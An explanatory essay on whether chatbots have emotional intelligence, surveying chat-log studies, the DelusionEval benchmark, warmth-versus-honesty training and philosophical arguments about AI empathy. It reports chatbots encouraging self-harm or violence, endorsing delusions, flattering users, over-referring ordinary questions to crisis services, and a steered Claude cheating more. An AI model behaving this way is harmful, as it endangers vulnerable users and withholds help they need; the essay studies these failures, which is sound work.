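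That test used only ten messages, and the models are old. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between chatbots and 19 people who reported psychological harm from using them. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages, and two researchers checked every one it had marked as suicidal or violent.

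Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots acknowledged their painful feelings in 66% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%. In about 10%, or roughly seven cases, they encouraged or assisted self-harm. They did worse with the 82 messages about violence towards others, encouraging violent thoughts in 33% of cases and discouraging violence in 17%, according to the paper's chart. One sentence in the text gives 17% for encouragement, probably by mistake, since the introduction also gives a third.

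The researchers sought out people who had come to harm, so these rates don't measure how often chatbots fail ordinary users. They do show that a chatbot can acknowledge feelings well and still fail to protect the person.

### What happens in long conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations from 18 such users to see whether newer models would do better. After each user message, a newer model received the conversation so far and wrote its own reply. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming a special bond with the user.

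The table shows how often each type of behaviour appeared in replies. The first row covers the replies users received at the time, and the second covers GPT-4o's new replies to the same messages.

| Replies | Sycophantic | Delusional | Relationship-building | Assisting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots (mostly GPT-4o) | 62% | 86% | 67% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, replayed | 36% | 50% | 36% | 7% |
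| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 16% | 11% | under 1% |

The fall between the first two rows is not progress, because Moore and colleagues picked the conversations for their bad original replies, so a second attempt was likely to look better. The original chatbots may also have had instructions or memories of earlier chats that the replay left out. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 is fairer and shows a large improvement.

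Not all of the other newer models improved. Grok 4.20 without extended reasoning gave delusional replies 70% of the time and assisted harm nearly as often as the original chatbots. Claude Opus 4.7 built up the relationship with the user in 27% of replies, twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Across model families, neither size nor extra reasoning reliably helped. In its written reasoning, a Qwen model often justified its replies as fiction or role-play.

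Models that avoid causing harm don't always protect users from it. The small Qwen3.5-9B was among the best at not feeding delusions, but it discouraged harm in only 5% of the replies where the researchers looked for this, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4.

Most of the test used no more than 20 messages of history, whereas some of these users had exchanged thousands. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.4 also became more likely to give delusional replies and less likely to discourage violence. A chatbot may keep agreeing because it agreed earlier in the conversation, but length still affected delusional replies, relationship-building replies and the discouraging of harm after Moore and colleagues allowed for how often the behaviour had already occurred.

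In the 2025 test, by contrast, the models did slightly better when real therapy transcripts came before the ten messages. Those transcripts showed a trained therapist at work, which suggests that the content of a long history matters as well as its length.

DelusionEval has weaknesses. Its judge, GPT-5.1, comes from the same company as the model that did best. The judge's marking instructions come from the chat-log study, where a Gemini model that followed them agreed with the human majority 78% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how well GPT-5.1 marks. Each model also had to continue a conversation that another chatbot had steered, and it might never have let the conversation go that far itself.

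### What developers have changed

By August 2025, after press reports of suicides among teenagers who had confided in chatbots, OpenAI had said that ChatGPT would respond with more empathy, direct people to crisis lines and other help, and pass conversations to human reviewers when a user indicated a risk of physical harm, according to Moore and colleagues' study of chat logs. Anthropic also restricted how Claude handles mental health problems, and Character.AI, which hosts chatbots that play characters, said it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18.

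Crisis lines and human reviewers provide help from outside the conversation, so they don't depend on the model judging every reply well. Making a model more empathetic carries the risks described above unless the developer also checks what the model agrees with. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 suggests that OpenAI's training has helped, but DelusionEval tested the models outside the ChatGPT app, so it doesn't measure the app's extra safeguards or the effect of its memory, which OpenAI has said can sometimes make sycophancy worse.

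Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots neither claim to be sentient nor express romantic or platonic interest in users. In the chat logs they studied, conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. The researchers also ask companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline conversations, since outsiders now depend on the few people who volunteer their logs.

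Safeguards can also trigger when they aren't needed. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks around ordinary test questions. A Llama model's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes sent the user to crisis services instead of answering. A response like that would leave someone frightened about a symptom without the answer they need.

### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

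Shi and colleagues think the main mistake is using one tone for everything. They trained the same three small models on 4,803 examples from the kinds of task they later tested. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, which they call adaptive, the tone depended on the subject: direct for mathematics, firm when the user was seeking agreement, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

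Training on examples that matched the tasks prevented most of the earlier damage, even when every reply was warm. The Llama model lost 14 points on mathematics after neutral training on general chats but only 1 point after warm training on the matched examples. Making a model warmer therefore does not necessarily make it worse at arithmetic or factual recall.

The adaptive tone helped most with honesty, measured by whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. Shi and colleagues compared warm and adaptive training six times, three with general chats and three with matched examples, and the adaptive version was more honest each time. With the matched examples, warm training made all three models less honest than before, by 9 to 23 points.

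The drawback was less empathy. A model rated replies to counselling questions from 1 to 5, and the uniformly warm version scored higher in five of the six comparisons. The gap was nearly a point or more after training on general chats, but under 0.1 in two of the three comparisons with matched examples. The matched examples therefore narrowed the trade-off without removing it. Rewarding one model directly for empathy also made it less honest and worse at recalling facts, though the researchers tried this only once.

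None of these methods came close to eliminating sycophancy. On a test designed to provoke agreement, the adaptive tone raised the share of replies in which the Llama model resisted agreeing with the user from 4% to 10%. Clear instructions to put accuracy before warmth didn't solve the problem either, and GPT-4o-mini still agreed 89% of the time with the best prompt. These are small or old models, and the GPT-5.4 results show that a larger developer can do much better. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but have not tested this.

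## Is it right to call this emotional intelligence?

Calling a chatbot emotionally intelligent can lead people to expect things that nobody has measured. They may assume that it will handle a crisis well because it did well on a test, or that it cares how the crisis ends. Specialists in psychological testing mostly object to the first assumption, and philosophers and psychologists who study empathy mostly object to the second.

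### The case for the name

On the ability view, emotional intelligence is a matter of performance. Mayer and colleagues' 2016 definition requires valid reasoning with emotions and emotion-related information, which a marker can judge from the answers alone. Models choose the right answers more often than most people do. Anyone who calls a person emotionally intelligent, but not a machine that gives the same answers, needs a reason that this part of the definition doesn't supply.

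People also find the replies empathetic. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, set aside whether AI can be empathetic and ask whether its "expressions of empathy" can help people. The four had disagreed about whether empathy is good, but they agree that people can benefit from feeling understood, even when the words come from a machine.

They also gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic empathy experiments and report that it lacked several human failings. It didn't hold back with strangers, its sympathy didn't fade over time, it treated different groups alike, and it wouldn't break rules of fairness to favour someone it had sympathised with. The testing was informal and done for a short opinion article. Later work casts doubt on the equal treatment, since *The Personalization Trap* found that the quality of models' advice varied with the user's age and gender.

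Alongside its praise, the article warns that people who get used to a chatbot's tireless sympathy may find their friends' sympathy disappointing, or lose the habit of giving it, much as drivers who rely on GPS may forget how to find their way. It also warns that unconditional sympathy may encourage harmful behaviour, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments on over-agreeable advice have since given that concern some support.

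Being comforted by a text is weak evidence about what produced it, because a shop-bought condolence card can be comforting too. The case for calling this emotional intelligence therefore rests mainly on test scores. Schlegel and colleagues conclude from theirs that models can generate responses "consistent with accurate knowledge" about emotions and how to regulate them. This leaves open how a model reaches its answers, which they list as a limitation, and they say their results don't address affective empathy. Elsewhere in the article, they credit ChatGPT-4 with cognitive empathy and suggest that such models may be strong candidates for artificial general intelligence. Multiple-choice scores support the cautious conclusion much better than these stronger claims.

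### Does empathy need a motive?

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". They are writing about medicine, where they say a clinician follows a patient's shifting emotions and imagines what the illness is like for that person. They accept that AI may become very good at cognitive empathy, but point out that psychopaths can be good at it too and use it to manipulate people.

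Montemayor and colleagues cite evidence that patients tell a doctor more of their history when they sense that the doctor is attuned to them. Patients are also more likely to follow treatment when they think the doctor is worried about them, which matters because about half of medical recommendations go unfollowed. People with cancer cope better if they felt that the doctor empathised when giving the diagnosis. Montemayor and colleagues argue that these benefits depend on someone paying attention to the patient out of a wish to help, because that wish guides what the person notices. In their view, AI has no such wish, so it can pick out what matters to a patient only by accident.

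Their argument does not depend on consciousness. They say a person can give empathy without any particular inner sensation, and that attending to one's own state can even get in the way. A conscious machine without the motive to help would also fail their test, so evidence that models might be conscious would not refute their argument.

A model's supportive replies are not accidental, because developers trained it to give them reliably. A smoke alarm likewise has no wish to save anyone, but it goes off in a fire by design. The training may still reward the wrong things, though. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, flattered people who needed advice. Unlike a friend who wants to help, a model trained mainly to please may have no reason to say something unwelcome.

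The evidence about patients also concerns what they perceive. If the benefits come from feeling that someone cares, it is an open question whether patients who know they are talking to AI could get some of them. Montemayor and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would need to test this. "Impossible" is therefore too strong for the clinical benefits, even if it is right about empathy as the paper defines it.

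They object to the name even if a program works well. They think a kind of smart journal that helps people reflect on their feelings could be useful and ethically acceptable, but ask why anyone should call it empathy when "AI feedback on emotions" would describe it. They fear that health systems short of money will use the word "empathy" to lower patients' expectations of human care.

*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a 2026 plan for a research review, argues that critics who say AI must feel in order to be empathetic set a higher standard than health care usually does. Health care typically defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which AI could plausibly do. But Montemayor and colleagues, who also write about health care, dispute that definition.

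Mark Davis, a psychologist quoted by APS Observer, thinks the word "empathy" causes much of this trouble. He and his co-authors warn against the "jingle fallacy", the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. They want researchers to say whether they mean perspective taking, sharing an emotion or compassion. The two sides could then agree that AI can take a patient's perspective and disagree only about whether that is enough for good care.

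Other critics think that something more basic than empathy is missing. *The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"* argues that patients are entitled to expect recognition, in the philosopher Hegel's sense of each person acknowledging the other. *Why care resists coding* points to the caregiver's responsibility towards someone vulnerable. Both arguments would still apply if patients rated a chatbot highly.

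### Cost and care

Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, notes that people like AI's empathetic replies until they learn that AI wrote them. She gives two explanations, which Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, set out and dispute. One is that recipients who know that AI wrote the words can't feel that anyone is sharing their pain or joy. The other is that human empathy is demanding and limited, so offering it shows that the recipient matters, while AI gives up no time or emotion to reply. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, which Perry co-wrote, adds that a chatbot would respond with similar enthusiasm to anyone else.

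Tagesson and Stenseke, philosophers at Lund University, reply that a recipient's attitude can't settle the matter, because a parent's empathy has value even if the child doesn't believe in it. They add that attitudes change. In one experiment, people led to believe that an AI had a caring motive found it more empathetic than people who believed it was manipulative or had no motive. They also expect a chatbot tuned to one person, and devoted to them above all others, to seem more genuine than today's general-purpose systems.

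In the example of the parent, the child's doubt doesn't make the parent's empathy any less real. By the same reasoning, a user's trust can't make false empathy real. The experiment with caring motives shows that perceived empathy depends on what people believe. It leaves open whether the system has any other kind. A devoted chatbot would make its user feel special without having to sacrifice anything.

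Tagesson and Stenseke also question whether it matters how much empathy demands of someone. They cite a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathetic and more likely to hug someone from another social group. Tagesson and Stenseke argue that the people who were hugged would hardly think less of the hug if they learned the reason for it. This is a good argument against requiring effort, though the hug still took someone's time. A nurse who finds kindness easy is no less kind than one who finds it exhausting. Effort seems to be a sign of caring rather than a part of it, and readers are poor judges of how much effort a reply took. Participants in Wenger and colleagues' experiments thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones.

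The remaining issue is the absence of care, which Tagesson and Stenseke do not claim to have disproved. They accept that there may be principled reasons to deny that AI has empathy, and say only that recipients' attitudes aren't one of them. Desmond Ong, a psychologist also quoted by APS Observer, gives a different reason why human empathy matters. It builds a relationship that both people can rely on later, since the one who gives comfort now may need it in the future.

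### "Pretend empathy"

Sherry Turkle, who has long studied people's relationships with machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Artificial Intimacy* in 2026. Montemayor and colleagues quote her older view that simulated intelligence may be intelligence but simulated emotion cannot be emotion. On that view, a machine could be intelligent about emotions without having any, which is close to what the ability view allows.

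Turkle has recently objected to how chatbots present themselves. Interviewed by Laine Perfas (2026) in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?*, she called their use of the first person their "original sin", because there is no "I" there. She said that after the best conversation of your life, the chatbot doesn't care whether you cook pasta or kill yourself. In the abstract of her lecture *Artificial Intimacy*, Turkle (2023) also argued that chatbots can only simulate empathy because they "have not known the arc of human life".

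Sherry Turkle is at least as worried about what happens to people. According to her website, users start to think that "pretend empathy is empathy enough" and redefine human care by what machines can do. This could happen whatever goes on inside a model. The evidence for it so far is mixed. Kitson (2026), in *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*, reports interviews with parents whose children are convinced that there is a person inside the computer or phone, but interviews can't show how common this is. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people felt almost as understood by an over-agreeable chatbot as by the people in their lives, but Wenger and colleagues' participants still tended to choose a human.

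Developers could answer part of Turkle's objection by training chatbots to show understanding without claiming to feel anything. She would presumably still object to using a chatbot as a substitute for a friend.

### Can a test made for people measure a model?

Critics of the tests raise a separate objection that doesn't depend on the word "empathy". *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) sets two conditions for a valid measure: the thing being measured must exist in whatever is taking the test, and changes in it must cause changes in the score. A thermometer meets both conditions, because air has a temperature and warming the air makes the reading rise. A questionnaire that works for people may not meet them when a model fills it in, because the same answer can have a different cause.

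*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends removing test content that presupposes a body, feelings or a life history. It also recommends rewording the questions and comparing parallel versions, in case the model is repeating a test from its training data.

The objection is strongest for traits such as anxiety, which in people involves a lasting self and something to lose. It is weaker for abilities. Someone who has never had a supervisor can still work out that Alfonso feels relieved when an unpleasant one leaves. A language model could therefore have the ability these tests are meant to measure, but researchers still have to show that its scores come from that ability.

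Consistent answers don't show that a test measures emotional intelligence in language models. The six models in Schlegel and colleagues' study gave much the same answers every time and agreed closely with one another. But *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* points out that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity. Bathroom scales that always read two kilos too heavy, for example, are reliable but inaccurate.

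Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. When Sun and colleagues swapped the explanations of events, some models changed their answers to match, which suggests they were using the explanations. But irrelevant user profiles lowered most models' scores in *The Personalization Trap*, so the scores depend on more than emotional understanding.

The word "intelligence" also implies that someone who does well on one emotional task will tend to do well on others. In FACET, models that were better at answering questions did not tend to be better at replying to people. But people's emotional skills are not as strongly correlated as this objection assumes. In Schlegel and colleagues' samples, pairs of tests meant to measure the same kind of emotional skill correlated at only .18 to .50. One pair, a short STEM and GECo management, correlated at .26 in a group of 90 people and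 .50 in a group of 97.

Part of the reason is that short tests are noisy, and noise hides a real relationship. The usual correction divides the correlation r by the square root of the product of the two tests' internal consistencies, α₁ and α₂, which here are .48 and .49:

corrected r = r / √(α₁ × α₂)

0.26 / √(0.48 × 0.49) = 0.54

0.50 / √(0.48 × 0.49) = 1.03

The correction is rough, since no true correlation can exceed 1. In people, the relationship between these two tests could be anywhere from moderate to almost perfect. Data from about 90 people are not enough to estimate it precisely, so data from nine models are certainly not enough to show that emotional skills are organised differently in machines. The model results do show that it's unsafe to infer from a model's score on one task how it will do on another, although the term "emotional intelligence" encourages that inference.

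### Whose emotions?

Salovey and Mayer's original definition covers a person's own feelings as well as other people's, and two of the four branches, using emotions and managing them, depend heavily on the person's own feelings. A system without emotions has no mood to use and no feelings of its own to manage.

Elyoseph and colleagues avoided this problem by rewording their test, but Schlegel and colleagues left the GECo regulation questions unchanged. In one question, you have finished an important project, but your boss complains that you neglected your other work, and you are very irritated. The helpful thoughts are that bosses are never fully satisfied and that the client was very pleased. The harmful ones are that you should have been better organised, and that the boss is always unfair and you should consider quitting.

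A model that picks the helpful thoughts shows that it knows which thoughts are likely to calm someone down. Schlegel and colleagues' phrase about accurate knowledge describes that result well, but "emotion regulation" does not, because nobody has shown that the model had any irritation to regulate.

It is reasonable to defend the name on the grounds that the user's emotions are the ones that matter in a conversation with a chatbot, but this narrows the claim to intelligence about other people's emotions. For the rest of the model of emotional intelligence to apply, a system would need internal states of its own that it could notice and adjust. Claude's "desperate" vector might be such a state. Strengthening it made Claude more likely to cheat, but in those experiments the researchers, not Claude, adjusted it.

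### Does understanding emotions require having them?

Experience helps people understand what others feel. Someone who has lost a parent often knows what to say to a friend who has just lost one. But a midwife can understand a frightened mother without having had a child, and Montemayor and colleagues' comparison with psychopaths assumes that people can read emotions accurately without sharing them. Two models in CAREBench also came slightly closer to the writers' own ratings than human observers did, which would be hard to explain if only those who have emotions could understand them.

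Montemayor and colleagues draw on Wittgenstein for a subtler argument. When a friend winces, they argue, we respond to her directly, without recalling how our own face looks when we are in pain and inferring that she must be in pain too. AI, in their view, can only make inferences. People and machines may really differ in how they reach a judgement, but an ability test scores only the judgement. The argument is stronger for affective empathy than for understanding emotions.

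Lack of experience might still leave gaps. *Too Categorical to be Human* found that models treat the same emotion much more uniformly across situations than people do, as one might expect of a system that has read about guilt but never felt it in a particular situation. Training that rewards typical answers could produce the same uniformity, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

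### Why questionnaires about feeling don't help

*Heartificial Intelligence* tried to measure affective empathy in models directly. Williams and Rosman gave 11 models the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, on which people rate how often statements about caring for others and sharing their feelings apply to them. They told the models to answer as if evaluating their own emotional experiences. GPT-4o scored highest, with 14, and five models scored 0. Psychology students in an earlier study averaged about 44.6. Williams and Rosman conclude that models have much less affective empathy than people.

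The scores of zero are suspicious. The questionnaire has 16 statements, each worth 0 to 4 points, and half describe indifference, so disagreeing with those earns points. On the standard scoring, a model that answered "never" to everything would score 8 × 4 = 32. To score 0, it would have to answer "never" to every caring statement and "always" to every indifferent one. Even a group of adolescents with behaviour problems averaged 40.5. The models may have failed to give usable answers, or the scoring may have gone wrong.

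Correct scores would also be weak evidence about feeling. A developer can train a chatbot to deny or profess feelings, which would change its score even if anything it felt stayed the same. The questionnaire therefore can't meet the condition that changes in what it measures cause the changes in its score. Inzlicht and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT implied it shared their feelings while also stating that it couldn't share feelings as people do. Neither kind of sentence is good evidence of what, if anything, it feels.

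Williams and Rosman acknowledge that self-report is a weak measure of affective empathy, but still treat the low scores as a sign that models lack emotional experience. The scores can't be strong evidence of that, because few people would have concluded that GPT-4o felt other people's pain if it had scored as high as 60.

### What "functional emotions" change

Looking inside a model avoids some of these problems, because it gives researchers something to measure other than what the model says about itself. Anthropic compares Claude to an actor whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance, and argues that its emotion representations matter whether or not they correspond to feelings. The steering experiments support that argument. Strengthening the "desperate" vector sometimes changed what Claude did while its written reasoning stayed calm, which makes it hard to maintain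 that a model's emotional language is only superficial.

But an actor can play grief convincingly while feeling cheerful, so the experiments don't show that Claude feels anything. They also don't show that Claude has the motive that Montemayor and colleagues find missing. The "loving" vector became more active before every reply in one test, whatever the user felt, and strengthening it made Claude more sycophantic. That looks more like a manner of speaking than concern for a particular person.

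### Three separate claims

"Emotional intelligence" can refer to knowledge about emotions, skill in using that knowledge with a person, or having emotions oneself. A system could have the knowledge without the skill, and could have both without having emotions, so each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

To show that a model has emotional knowledge, researchers need to test it on new questions that people have also answered, with each question worded in several ways. The model's answer should change when a relevant detail changes, but not when an irrelevant one does. For example, a writer who got the job and keeps picking up the phone to tell Mum is probably grieving for her. If the writer then remembers that Mum is on a long flight, the model should no longer infer grief. If a stored profile says that the writer is wealthy, the model should still infer it.

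A model can show skill with a person only in conversation. People with real problems who know they are talking to AI are the best judges of whether they felt understood. Researchers also need to follow what happens to them, because people often like replies that mislead them. A fair comparison with a human supporter would give both the same time and information. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that the requirements depend on the use. An AI care assistant may only need to be helpful, but in psychotherapy or the treatment of long-term illness, patients' sense that someone truly cares for them is linked to better outcomes. A chatbot's success in customer service would therefore be poor evidence that it can do a therapist's job.

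High scores and comforting replies are not good evidence that a model has emotions, since a system trained on enough human writing could produce both without them. Researchers first have to define emotion. If they mean a lasting state that reorganises attention and priorities, as Goldenberg does, they can look for one inside a model, and may find some of those functions and not others. If they mean a feeling, they need a theory of which systems can feel, and scientists don't agree on one. A model's reports of its own feelings would be useful evidence only if researchers could show that the reports depend on the states they describe, and not just on how developers trained the model to talk about itself.
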